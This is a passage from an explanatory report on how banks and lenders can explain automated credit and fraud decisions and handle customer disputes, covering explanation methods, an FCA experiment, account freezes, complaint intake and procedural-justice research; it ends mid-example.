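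Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies them to loan refusals. The lender starts with the reference customer's profile, switches the factors one by one to Joan's figures, and averages each factor's effect on the score over every possible order. Joan's three factors can be switched in six orders. In three of them, the debt is switched before the card use and lowers the score by 60 points. In the other three, her card use is already at 70%, so the debt lowers the score by 90. The average is 75. The values for all the factors add up to the 150 points that separate Joan from the reference customer. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any type of model.

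Even an exact total may not show the customer which input is wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how lenders often group related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that match the reasons they can give an applicant. If Joan's lender put card use and debts together, the group would account for 130 of the 150 points and her main reason would be "credit history". *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a large contribution from card borrowing could mean a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

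According to the same paper, an exact total does not show that the lender chose a suitable reference customer. If Joan's lender had picked one who used 5% of her card limit instead of 30%, card use would account for 80 points and the debt for 75. Card use would then become the main reason, even though Joan's own finances were the same.

The lender produces a counterfactual explanation by altering Joan's figures until her score reaches 530. She would have been accepted with a monthly income of £3,800, or if she had used only 15% of her card limit, or with no debt in collection. Only the last of these points to the error. A lender that prefers changes within the customer's control might well tell her about the card limit instead. With a limit of £3,000, Joan would then pay off £1,650 to make up for a debt she doesn't owe. To reduce this risk, the lender can calculate what would have happened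 without each damaging entry from an outside source, and show her those results first.

None of these methods tests whether the formula itself is reasonable. Suppose Joan has £20,000 in savings, but the formula leaves savings out. Her savings don't affect her score, so they won't appear in any of the explanations, and she would have to notice that they were missing in order to object.

### Which errors people notice

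*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people notice both kinds of mistake. The researchers, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, and the University of Warwick, asked 8,860 UK adults from an online panel to judge five invented credit card applications each. Participants read an applicant's profile, which they had to treat as their own and as true, and then the lender's message. They chose whether to accept or challenge the decision and earned money for correct answers.

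Two of the five decisions were correct, an acceptance and a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals. One used wrong data, because the lender's message included a debt collection account that was not in the profile. The other two used accurate data but flawed logic. In one, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 because of a single debt collection account. In the other, it left an income of £280,000 out of the calculation.

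The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four types of explanation:

- **Data list:** all six pieces of data available to the algorithm, whether or not it used them, with their sources and the averages for past applicants.
- **Factor list:** only the data the algorithm used, with the importance of each item and whether it helped or hurt the application.
- **Combination:** the factor list with sources and averages added.
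- **Combination plus rule:** the same, with the exact rule behind the decision, such as refusing anyone with a debt collection account in the past 24 months.

The table gives the share of correct judgments in the data-list group and how far each other group differed from it, in percentage points. The last two rows show what participants thought of the explanations.

| | Data list | Factor list | Combination | Combination plus rule |
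|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Relevant factor left out | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Thought they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |

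The data list made the wrong entry slightly harder to spot than the factor list did, but it helped people challenge flawed logic. People who saw the data list accepted the correct refusal about as often as the other groups, so they were not simply challenging every decision. Adding the rule to the combination cut successful challenges to the overweighted factor from 71% to 59%, and to the missing factor from 36% to 31%.

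The two-point gap on wrong data widens when participants have to say what was wrong. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that 69% of successful challengers in the data-list group gave incorrectly entered information as their reason, against 80% in the factor-list group. Multiplying these figures by the challenge rates suggests that about 64% of the data-list group challenged the wrong entry and gave the right reason, compared with about 76% of the factor-list group. This matters because a reviewer who receives the wrong objection may check the wrong thing.

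People who saw more of the algorithm's workings felt better able to challenge it, but on average they judged its decisions less accurately. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025) report in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* that the public wants a right to an explanation when a lender refuses credit. But a lender that asks customers which explanation they prefer may choose one that helps them less.

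Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the pattern. First, a wrong entry may stand out more when there is less to read. In the wrong-data case, the factor list had one row and the data list had six. Second, people who see the algorithm's logic may check whether it followed its rule but forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. The experiment was not designed to test either explanation.

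The results on flawed logic have another plausible explanation. Only the data list included the applicant's very high income in the lender's message, beside an average of about £43,000 for past applicants. The combination left it out because the algorithm had not used it. The researchers therefore never tested a message that showed all the data and marked the factors that counted, which might have helped people find both kinds of error.

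The results probably overstate how many errors real customers would find. Participants had the correct facts in front of them and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and three of the five decisions were wrong. A real applicant has to remember her debts or look them up. The answers to the logic cases are also debatable, because the researchers used their own simplified model of who would miss a payment to decide which refusals were wrong. The differences between the groups are more useful than the percentages. A lender should test its own notices with planted errors before relying on them.

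### Two notices for the same refusal

Joan's lender could send her this notice:

> Thank you for your recent application. We assess applications using a range of information, including data from credit bureaus. Unfortunately, you did not meet our lending criteria on this occasion. The main reason was your credit history. You are welcome to apply again in the future.

The notice is accurate, but Joan can do little with it. She might guess that her card balance is the problem and start paying it off. To find the false debt, she would have to order her file from each bureau without knowing which one the lender used or what to look for.

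The lender could instead write:

> On 3 November 2026 our system refused your application for a £3,000 loan. No member of staff took part in the decision. You scored 445, and we lend to people who score 530 or more. Three facts lowered your score. The most important is a debt in collection. Ridgeway Credit Bureau's report of 2 November shows that you have owed Northway Mobile £412 since March 2026. Without this debt, you would have scored 535 and we would have approved the loan. The second is that you owed £2,100 on a card with a £3,000 limit on 31 October, according to the same report. The third is your income, which you gave on your application form as £2,100 a month. We used no other information about you to calculate the score. If any of this is wrong, or we have left out something important, you can call us on the number above or reply to this message, quoting L-2047. You can send us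 evidence and ask for a review by a member of staff who can change the decision. We will answer within one month. You can also ask Ridgeway to correct its report, using the contact details below.

Joan has never been a Northway customer, so she can recognise the error immediately. She can ask Ridgeway to remove the debt, and she can tell the lender which entry to check. She also knows that the correction would reverse the refusal, so she can ask the lender to review this application instead of submitting a new one. If the debt were hers, she would learn that disputing it was unlikely to help.

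The lender left out the formula because seeing the exact rule made participants in the FCA experiment worse at finding errors. It asks Joan what is missing so that she thinks beyond the listed facts, although the experiment did not test that question. A model with 40 inputs would need a second list for the less important data, since the false entry might be among them.

### When the bank can't give its reasons

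Fraud systems need more secrecy. If a bank disclosed that it holds every first payment above £1,000 to a new recipient, thieves would send £999. Detailed reasons would also help them adjust their payments until one got through. A bank can therefore justify withholding its thresholds and the weights it gives to different signals, the kind of information the Santander customer wanted.

That argument gives the bank less reason to withhold facts about the customer's own payment. The bank can identify the payment it stopped and ask whether she made it. It can often also give a broad reason without revealing the cut-off, as the HSBC agent did in the Channel Islands case.

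The law imposes stricter secrecy when a bank suspects money laundering. The bank must send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency in Britain or the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in the United States. Section 333A of Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it an offence for bank staff to reveal that someone has made a report if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. American law forbids a bank to disclose a report or any information that would reveal its existence.

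A British bank may also ask the agency for consent before it moves suspect money. The agency has seven working days to reply. If it refuses, the bank generally has to wait up to 31 more days, and a court can extend that period. A customer may therefore be locked out of her account for weeks. The staff she speaks to may know the reason but could commit a crime by telling her.

If a bank explained every freeze except those that followed a report of suspected crime, customers could guess from the missing explanation that they had been reported. The bank therefore needs to give the same neutral message for every freeze based on suspected crime, including the many that never lead to a report. It should not use that message for other freezes. When a technical fault keeps an account locked, as happened to the Monzo customer, the bank can tell the customer about the fault.

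Even when the bank suspects a crime, it can usually tell the customer when it restricted the account, which services still work, what documents it needs and how to complain. It can also ask routine questions about a particular deposit. This gives an innocent customer something specific to respond to, even if she doesn't know what the bank suspects.

Someone else has to check the information that the customer cannot see. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service can accept a bank's evidence in confidence and give the customer only an edited version or a summary. This let the ombudsman in the redundancy payment case weigh reasons that HSBC kept from the customer. In the EU, a company may try to withhold part of an explanation as a trade secret. The CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court,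 which decides how much the customer may see. American bank supervisors can read suspicious activity reports, but they mainly examine a bank's controls and do not generally decide whether the bank was right to freeze a particular customer's account.

Outside reviewers depend on the bank's records. The ICO's draft guidance recommends systems that can produce an audit trail of the main points in a decision and the factors considered at each one. If a bank has kept only the final risk score, an ombudsman can see that the score was high but can't tell whether it was justified.

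## Taking in the dispute and limiting harm while it is open

A customer who finds a mistake still has to get her dispute to someone who can check it, and she may have to manage without her money until then. The firm has to recognise genuine disputes among many others and decide how far to restrict her account while it investigates.

### Channels, identity and evidence

An online form costs little to run and collects the facts in a useful order. The CFPB (2022) describes its complaint form as having five steps: the customer picks the product, picks the type of problem, explains in her own words what happened and what she wants, names the company, and says whether she is acting for herself or someone else. The free-text step is important because a menu can list only the problems its designers expected.

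A firm needs a telephone line and a postal address or branch as well as a form in its banking app, because some customers can't log in and some find writing difficult. Phone calls cost more, but the employee can ask follow-up questions immediately.

Whichever channel a customer uses, she should get a dated reference number, because she may need to prove that she raised the dispute. The CFPB now tells people to dispute an entry with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency. In its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people complaining about the three big American credit bureaus said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. Equifax reported an earlier dispute in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure roughly matched what customers said. Some customers may have been wrong, but that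 would not explain why the bureaus' figures differ so much.

The firm also has to check that it isn't dealing with an impostor. It can open a dispute after a light identity check, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, and ask for more proof before it releases money or discloses personal data. Stricter checks at the start keep out more impostors but also some genuine customers. Ms C, whose salary account HSBC froze, could not show her identification at a branch until she returned from abroad. NCLC objects to a bill in Congress partly because the bill would require people who get help with a complaint to the CFPB to provide sensitive identity documents.

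The firm should tell the customer at first contact which documents would settle the dispute. A payslip can explain a salary payment, and an invoice can explain a large transfer. A customer can't easily prove that she never borrowed from a lender, so the firm should ask the lender for the contract. In EWN's *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa*, the head of the country's financial ombud scheme similarly says that the most effective complaints are often the simplest, with a clear account of events and documents such as emails or statements.

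### Chatbots and urgent cases

A chatbot can handle the first contact if its job is to collect facts, such as which payment the customer is disputing and why. It can do this at night and in several languages. It should pass the customer to an employee if they ask for one, can't access their money, report a scam, or have had to explain the same thing twice. It should not reject the dispute, because software would then have both made the decision and dismissed the challenge to it.

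The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) warns that rigid automated sorting could miss vulnerable customers with unusual needs. It wants the FCA to set clear expectations for passing cases to a person, including when a customer's own AI agent interacts with a firm's chatbot. The service has so far received very few complaints about firms' use of AI, so its warning is about a potential risk.

A firm can judge how urgent a dispute is by asking whether the customer has access to other money, whether the firm has blocked wages or benefits, whether rent is due this week, and whether money is still leaving the account. Depending on the answers, it can send the case to an employee the same day. Most disputes about credit files can wait longer, unless the customer is about to complete a house purchase. Some firms instead sort cases with sentiment analysis, software that estimates a customer's mood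 from her words, but mood is a poor measure of urgency. A customer who is furious about a £5 fee can wait longer than one who calmly mentions that she can't buy food. Employees should also read a random sample of the cases marked routine, since a customer may not know that her case is in the wrong queue.

### Disputes sent in bulk

Volume is a real problem, as complaints to the CFPB rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the 2025 complaints, 88% concerned credit or consumer reporting, and about 5.1 million were about the three big credit bureaus. NCLC's figure of 5 million people probably refers to these 5.1 million complaints. The number of people must be lower, because one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session.

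Some disputes come from credit-repair companies, which charge customers to challenge negative entries in their credit files. The United States may have as many as 46,000 of these companies, mostly one-person businesses. Some challenge accurate entries, hoping the bureau will delete them anyway. Bureaus have few employees to handle disputes. ProPublica (2026) reports that TransUnion had 171 workers answering disputes about 38 million items in 2021. If they had handled every item themselves, each worker would have had about half a minute per item. TransUnion says it has since hired more.

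It is less clear how many of the complaints are illegitimate. Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says credit-repair scams have hijacked the complaint system using bots and standard text. American Banker reports that under the Biden administration the CFPB said it had seen no credible evidence that credit-repair companies had caused the rise, but that its current leadership is more receptive to the idea.

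The companies' own reports don't establish how many complaints were fraudulent. The companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB in 2025 because they suspected fraud, but one bureau made more than 90% of those returns. Unless fraudsters strongly preferred that bureau, the total reflects how it labels complaints more than how many were fraudulent.

### Filters that reject genuine disputes

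American credit bureaus do not have to investigate disputes sent by third parties without the customer's permission, so they try to filter these disputes out. Clyburn (2022), who chaired a congressional subcommittee, wrote to the CFPB that the three bureaus had discarded at least 13.8 million disputes without investigation between 2019 and 2021. Nobody knows how many of these were genuine. Equifax looked for letters with identical wording and format from the same postal area, Experian compared ink colours and fonts, and TransUnion compared the size and colour of envelopes. The bureaus had dismissed legitimate complaints that used the template letters the CFPB publishes to help people dispute errors.

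Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, told ProPublica that her credit score had fallen by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that the debt was hers. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager saying she was not responsible for it. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute had come from her. She sued the three bureaus in January. TransUnion did not comment on her case, but said it can't change an entry without enough documents and clear instructions from the customer.

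The postcard could have included a code for Sheppard to enter online to confirm that she had written the letter. Entering it would have taken her a few minutes, but a company sending thousands of letters without permission would have struggled to get the codes. A credit-repair company that lacks permission can still be right that a debt is false. A bureau that receives 500 similar letters can group them and check the entries they dispute. If those entries all came from one furnisher, it may have made the same mistake 500 times.

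Another approach is to charge companies that send cases in bulk. The Financial Ombudsman Service charges professional representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a financial year, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules* (2026). Customers can still complain for free, and the service says that more of them, including vulnerable people, now do so directly. It also says that the cases that representatives still bring are more likely to succeed.

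The fee's effect on volume is harder to judge. The service received 47,300 complaints in the last quarter of 2025, down from 68,400 a year earlier, but about two-thirds of that drop came from complaints about motor finance commission. The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after ‘extraordinary demand’* reports that these fell from 14,400 to 400 over the same period, after the FCA paused their handling and announced plans for a compensation scheme.

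### Disputes drafted with AI

In a small sample, the Financial Ombudsman Service estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of responses to its investigators' initial assessments of cases. The figure covers only these later-stage replies, although Which? presents it as a share of complaints, so it provides little evidence of how often AI contributes to the first messages that banks receive.

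AI can help people who struggle with English or find it hard to organise their thoughts. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), the service's chief operating officer, writes that it can make a significant difference to some vulnerable customers. He also describes long, incoherent submissions that cite invented laws and past decisions. In extreme cases, professional representatives have sent more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision. Staff have to check the claims, which delays other people's cases. Firms receive similar complaints, though Harris says they are not yet a major operational problem.

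Rejecting text that looks AI-written would penalise the people whom AI helps most. It would also worsen the problem with bulk filters. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, notes that in 2023 the CFPB raised concerns about credit bureaus' software rejecting batches of complaints that share phrases. Two strangers who ask the same chatbot for help may well get similar letters, which such software could reject.

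A firm can instead ask every customer for a short summary of what is wrong, what they want and which document supports them. Staff can start with that summary and look up legal references only if the outcome depends on them. A customer whose letter cites an invented court case may still be right that the debt belongs to someone else.

### From holding one payment to freezing the account

While the dispute is open, the bank can choose among measures of increasing severity.

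| Measure | What the customer can still do | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | Use the rest of her money | One deposit or transfer looks suspicious | The held payment may be her wages or rent |
| Cap withdrawals | Buy food and pay small bills | The bank doubts where the balance came from | A thief can take the capped amount |
| Block until she proves her identity | Nothing until she passes the check | Someone else may control the account | She may be abroad or lack documents |
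| Freeze the account | Nothing until the bank finishes | Strong evidence of fraud, or a legal order | Her bills go unpaid, perhaps for weeks |

A cap should depend on the amount of money, not its source. HSBC's restriction to salary or benefits did not help Mrs W, who was self-employed. An identity block should end when the customer passes the check, but Ms C's account stayed blocked for two weeks after she showed her identification.

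According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), Wells Fargo used an automated system to flag accounts with suspicious deposits for employees to review. From at least 2011 until October 2016, if the bank then believed a deposit was fraudulent, it usually took the harshest measure and froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. Customers could not reach their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned it. More than a million customers were due over $160 million in compensation, or roughly $160 each.

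The CFPB called the filter faulty when it announced the order, but the order gives no error rate, so it does not show how many of the million customers were innocent. The bank could often have held only the suspicious deposit and left the rest of the money available, as it later did. The order required the bank to use a milder measure where this was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud, but still allowed full blocks where appropriate. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the order ended in January 2025.

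When a customer reports that money has already left her account, the bank can give her provisional credit while it investigates. American rules require this when an investigation runs past the initial deadline. The customer may need the £400 for rent, while the bank can easily wait for it. The bank also controls how long the investigation takes, so making it bear the cost gives it a reason to hurry. If the claim fails, the bank can take the credit back, but it may not recover the money from a dishonest customer who has already spent it. That risk is an argument for giving the bank a few days to investigate before it has to pay. A freeze gives the bank less reason to hurry, because the bank decides how long it lasts and the customer suffers most of the harm.

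### When to freeze and when to release

Suppose a bank suspects fraud on an account that holds £1,200. If it releases the money to a fraudster, £1,200 is lost. If it freezes an innocent customer's account for two weeks, the customer loses £300 through late fees and emergency borrowing. If p is the chance that the customer is a fraudster, releasing the money costs £1,200p on average and freezing it costs £300(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 20%, so releasing the money costs less on average when p is below 20%.

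The bank could also allow withdrawals of up to £300. If that spares an innocent customer all the harm, the average cost is only £300 times the probability of fraud, and the cap is better than a freeze until that probability reaches 50%.

| Chance of fraud | Release everything | Allow £300 | Freeze for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £60 | £15 | £285 |
| 20% | £240 | £60 | £240 |
| 50% | £600 | £150 | £150 |
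| 70% | £840 | £210 | £90 |

On these assumptions the cap always costs less than releasing everything, because it limits the theft and the innocent customer loses nothing. Assuming she loses nothing is optimistic if her rent is £900. If the cap still causes her £100 of harm, releasing everything is cheapest when the chance of theft is below 10%, the cap is cheapest between 10% and 40%, and a freeze is cheapest above 40%.

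Many alerts fall well below these levels. The hypothetical fraud filter described earlier stopped about eleven honest payments for every fraud, so each alert had about an 8% chance of being right. If alerts about accounts were equally reliable, a two-week freeze would cost £275 on average, compared with £99 for releasing the money and £25 for the cap.

The calculation treats a pound lost by the bank as equal to a pound lost by a customer with no savings, though she may lose her home if she is £300 short. It also ignores other victims. A scammer may have taken the £1,200 from a pensioner, who could get it back if the bank held on to it. Fraudsters may learn about the cap and take £300 from each of a hundred accounts. If the law forbids the bank to release the money, the calculation doesn't apply.

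If the bank finished its review in two days and the harm built up evenly, a two-day freeze would cost an innocent customer about £43. Freezing would then be better than releasing everything once the chance of fraud passed about 3%, and better than the £300 cap once it passed 12.5%. A bank that reviews cases quickly can therefore justify a brief freeze on much weaker suspicion, unless the customer has an urgent payment to make, such as rent due the next day.

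The hardest number to obtain is the chance of fraud. The bank can't treat a risk score of 80 out of 100 as an 80% chance unless it has checked that about 80% of accounts with that score turn out to be fraudulent. The chance also changes when the customer responds. A payslip that matches the suspicious deposit might reduce it from 30% to 2%, so the bank should repeat the calculation as soon as it receives one.

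## Giving the customer a fair hearing

A customer who sends her bank a payslip wants her money back and wants to know that somebody read the payslip. People judge a decision partly by how the decision-maker reached it, which psychologists call procedural justice. Distributive justice is about who gets what. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) also lists interactional justice, which covers adequate explanations and respectful treatment. A bank can do well on one kind of justice and badly on another. For example, HSBC decided in favour of Ms C, whose salary account it had frozen, but only after a missed call and an unexplained delay.

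### What makes a procedure feel fair

In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker published *Procedural Justice*, a book about their experiments on ways of settling disputes. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning the choice and presentation of evidence. In court, for example, the judge decides, but the parties control much of what the judge hears. People in the experiments thought a procedure was fairer when the two sides presented their own evidence, even though someone else made the decision. Thibaut and Walker's main explanation was that presenting your own case gives you a better chance of a just result.

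People also want control when nobody is judging them. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), lenders on the micro-lending site Kiva repeatedly brought up their own autonomy when they discussed fairness. They asked whether Kiva should decide the order of loans or let lenders sort the list themselves.

Another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed six rules for a fair procedure in 1980: it should be consistent, free of bias, based on accurate information, open to correction, representative of the concerns of those affected, and ethical. Tom Tyler later put more weight on what people infer about their standing from how they are treated. He argued that they look for voice (a chance to give their side), neutrality, respect and signs that the decision-maker has good motives. A customer may therefore value a hearing even if it doesn't change the result.

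The three lists overlap. A bank could translate them into its dispute procedure like this:

| What people look for | Whose idea | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, or control over the process | Thibaut and Walker, Tyler | Take the customer's statement and evidence before the reviewer decides, and let her answer new evidence |
| Consistency | Leventhal | Give two reviewers the same sample of cases and compare their answers |
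| Freedom from bias, or neutrality | Leventhal, Tyler | Set no targets for rejecting disputes |
| Accuracy | Leventhal | Check a disputed entry with whoever supplied it |
| Correctability | Leventhal | Reopen the case if new evidence arrives, and tell her about the ombudsman |
| Representativeness | Leventhal | Test the forms with self-employed customers and people who speak little English |
| Ethicality | Leventhal | Ask only for personal documents that bear on the dispute |
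| Respect | Tyler | Give her one named contact, so that she explains the problem once |
| Good motives | Tyler | Promise a date for the answer, keep to it, and explain any delay |

A bank's ordinary complaints procedure may not suit appeals against automated decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions on algorithmic decisions, found that many submissions proposed existing routes such as complaints desks and ombudsmen, but few asked whether these routes, which exist to catch human errors and biases, would suit algorithms. An employee who is used to checking whether colleagues followed the rules may overlook a bad rule that the software applied correctly.

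### Experiments on automated decisions

Most experiments on how people judge automated decisions use invented cases, so the participants have no money at stake. For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in Britain as they read about refused loans, accounts frozen on suspicion of money laundering, and other unwelcome decisions. Eight of them had had an account frozen in real life. One complained that with an automated system "there's no sense of negotiation".

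The researchers then divided 325 people online into five groups. Four groups each saw a different style of explanation, and the fifth saw none. The style made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. It mattered more to another 65 people, who saw all four styles applied to the same case. They tended to give the lowest ratings to explanations that compared the applicant with one similar past customer. A customer who receives a single letter sees only one style of explanation, as most of the larger group did.

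In the online studies, people who thought the process was fair also tended to think that the person deserved the outcome (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match). Perceived fairness was less strongly correlated with understanding the process (0.40). An explanation can therefore be clear without persuading the customer that the bank treated her fairly.

A right to contest the decision had a more definite effect in an experiment reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023). The 267 participants read about Kim, an invented applicant whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. Some read an explanation of the refusal, and some read that an employee checked the system's least confident decisions. Kim either had no way to contest the refusal, could send new information to the same decision-maker, or could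 ask a new person to decide again on the original information.

Participants rated seven aspects of the procedure from −3 to 3. The right to contest explained about 14% of the variation in average ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared of 0.14), which is a large effect by the usual convention. Ratings were about the same for the two ways to contest, and the employee's checks made no detectable difference. The explanation improved ratings of the information Kim received (0.22) but not of the procedure overall.

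Much of the gain came from the question about whether Kim could appeal, and participants had just read that Kim could. Ratings for voice were still negative, averaging −1.84 without a right to contest, −0.81 when Kim could send new information, and −0.65 when a new person would decide. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome stayed below −1 in all three groups, so participants evidently didn't think a right of appeal gave Kim much say. In their written comments, 47 wanted applicants to be able to discuss the case with a person, and 47 liked the speed of a process without one.

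Evidence on human involvement is mixed. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 223 people about a city that uses software to find illegal holiday rentals. Participants considered a person working with the software more able and more benevolent than the software alone. Those who thought the decision-maker was able and honest also rated the process as fairer. These results may differ from Kim's because of the setting or the person's role, since the bank employee in Kim's study saw only the low-confidence cases.

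Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) ran a larger and more recent experiment on hiring, reported in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They asked 1,919 American job seekers to imagine being assessed by an AI hiring system. Each made eight choices between two systems with randomly varied features. Participants were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a person decided after hearing the AI's suggestion than if the AI decided alone. Cutting the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% had almost the same effect, at 28.5 points. Smaller increases came from a human re-review after a rejection (15.6 points), a choice of human evaluation from the start (12.9), an explanation (12.8) and an independent bias audit (6.8). Participants cared about errors, but they also wanted a person to make the decision and a way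 to challenge it.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that customers may prefer human reviewers because they see them as easier to influence. In their online study, the preference was stronger among people who wanted more control over their lives. In an earlier loan experiment by Lyons and others, which Wang and colleagues cite, the type and speed of the review mattered more to rejected borrowers than who carried it out. A bank that can't offer every customer a long conversation may still please many with a quick and thorough review.

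### Feeling heard and getting the right answer

HSBC heard its customer's explanation of his redundancy payment and still made the wrong decision. Fairness ratings cannot reveal this kind of error, because the people who give them usually don't know what the right decision was.

Some critics argue that a chance to speak can pacify people without changing anything, and some evidence supports them. Wang and colleagues cite research by Lind and others in which people judged a decision fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to affect the decision. They also cite a 1977 experiment by Robert Folger in which having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it didn't improve the outcome. A bank that judges its dispute team by customer satisfaction could therefore improve its figures by training staff to listen sympathetically, even if they rejected the same disputes as before.

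The hiring experiment adds to this worry. An appeal can reverse up to three times as many wrongful rejections when a system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as when it rejects 10%. Yet participants valued the appeal about equally in both cases, with any difference probably smaller than three percentage points. They were told only that a re-review was available, so they may have assumed that a worse system would also have a worse appeal. The result therefore doesn't prove that appeals merely pacify people, but it does mean that a popular appeal procedure may correct very few errors.

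The best reason to hear customers out is that they have information the system lacks. The HSBC customer whose payments another bank had linked to a scam already had the evidence that HSBC waited weeks for. One of Binns and colleagues' interviewees said of the invented cases, "If you just ask them more questions you could find out they're fine."

*Second Opinions* offers evidence from real loans, although not from disputes. LendingClub, an American online lender, randomly selected some borrowers for verification, which allowed employees to review the algorithm's decisions. Borrowers who went through this review paid higher interest rates on average than others with identical credit profiles, and the increases helped predict defaults better than the algorithm alone. The employees had evidently learnt something the algorithm had missed. This supports the claim that a credit file leaves out useful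 facts, but those facts won't always help the customer.

A bank could test whether its hearings bring in such facts. For each dispute, the reviewer would record a provisional decision based on the file alone, then hear the customer and make the final decision. An independent panel would later look at all the evidence, including the customer's, and decide whether the disputed decision was right. Suppose the panel finds that 300 of 1,000 disputed decisions were wrong. The table shows three ways the hearings might turn out.

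| | File alone | Hearing only pacifies | Hearing adds facts | Hearing makes reviewers lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected, out of 300 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 112 |
| Right decisions reversed, out of 700 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 103 |
| Overturn rate | 12.5% | 12.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |

The overturn rate can't show whether hearings add facts or just make reviewers more generous to everyone, so the bank needs the panel to tell these apart. To measure pacification, the bank could ask customers before and after the hearing how fairly it had treated them. If customers whose wrong decisions were upheld rated the bank much fairer afterwards, the hearing soothed them without correcting the error. Hearings may well add facts in some cases and only soothe customers in others.

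Reviewers who have written down a provisional decision may be reluctant to abandon it. In a randomly chosen group of cases, the bank should have them hear the customer before they write one, and compare the results with those of the other cases. It could start with a few hundred disputes, since the panel's work would be expensive.

### People who never dispute

None of this helps customers who don't come forward. Some don't know that they can dispute a decision, or don't realise that it was wrong. It is also often unclear what customers may object to, according to an article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's online magazine. A bank can help by telling customers that they may dispute a fact, point out a missing circumstance or challenge a rule.

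Other customers expect no useful answer, which may be why half of the dissatisfied people in the FTC's follow-up planned to drop the matter. A dispute can also take up time worth more than the disputed amount. Someone who earns £13 an hour and spends four hours disputing a £40 payment has used time worth £52, even if the bank charges nothing. A customer with little English may give up at the form. The bank could offer the form in other languages and provide an interpreter by phone.

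It is harder to help customers who are afraid to appeal. If the bank froze an account over suspected fraud, the customer may worry that an appeal will lead it to call the police or close the account permanently. A woman whose partner reads her post may not want the bank to send a reply to her home. The bank can promise that an honest dispute won't count against customers, provided it keeps such disputes out of their credit scores. It can also let customers choose how it contacts them.

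Small losses at each step add up. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 70% suspect a mistake, 60% of those know they can dispute it, half of those think it worth the trouble and 80% of those finish the process, the lender receives 168 disputes. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 832 people with the wrong answer. If the lender raised the share who know about disputes from 60% to 90%, it would receive 252 disputes.

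These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to find because dispute records include only people who came forward. Researchers have started to study the problem in other fields. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes a project on how marginalised people in the urban north-east of the United States and rural South India deal with refusals of housing assistance that involved no algorithm. A bank could do something similar by phoning a random sample of customers who didn't dispute an adverse decision and asking whether they thought it was wrong and what stopped them from disputing it. Their answers would show how far the bank's dispute records misrepresent its errors.

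### When the customer loses

Many customers will lose their appeals because the original decision was right, and the result letter may be their only sign that anyone considered their case. In the experiment about Kim, 115 of the 133 participants who saw no explanation said the bank should give detailed reasons, and 34 wanted it to suggest what Kim could do next. Among the 134 who saw an explanation, 23 worried that too much information would be hard to understand. A good letter therefore addresses the customer's own objections and leaves out the general description of the system.

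Suppose Alan Moss, an invented applicant, applied to the same lender as Joan Petrie. He earns £2,000 a month and uses 60% of his card limit. His credit report showed two debts in collection, and he told the lender that neither was his. The reviewer could write:

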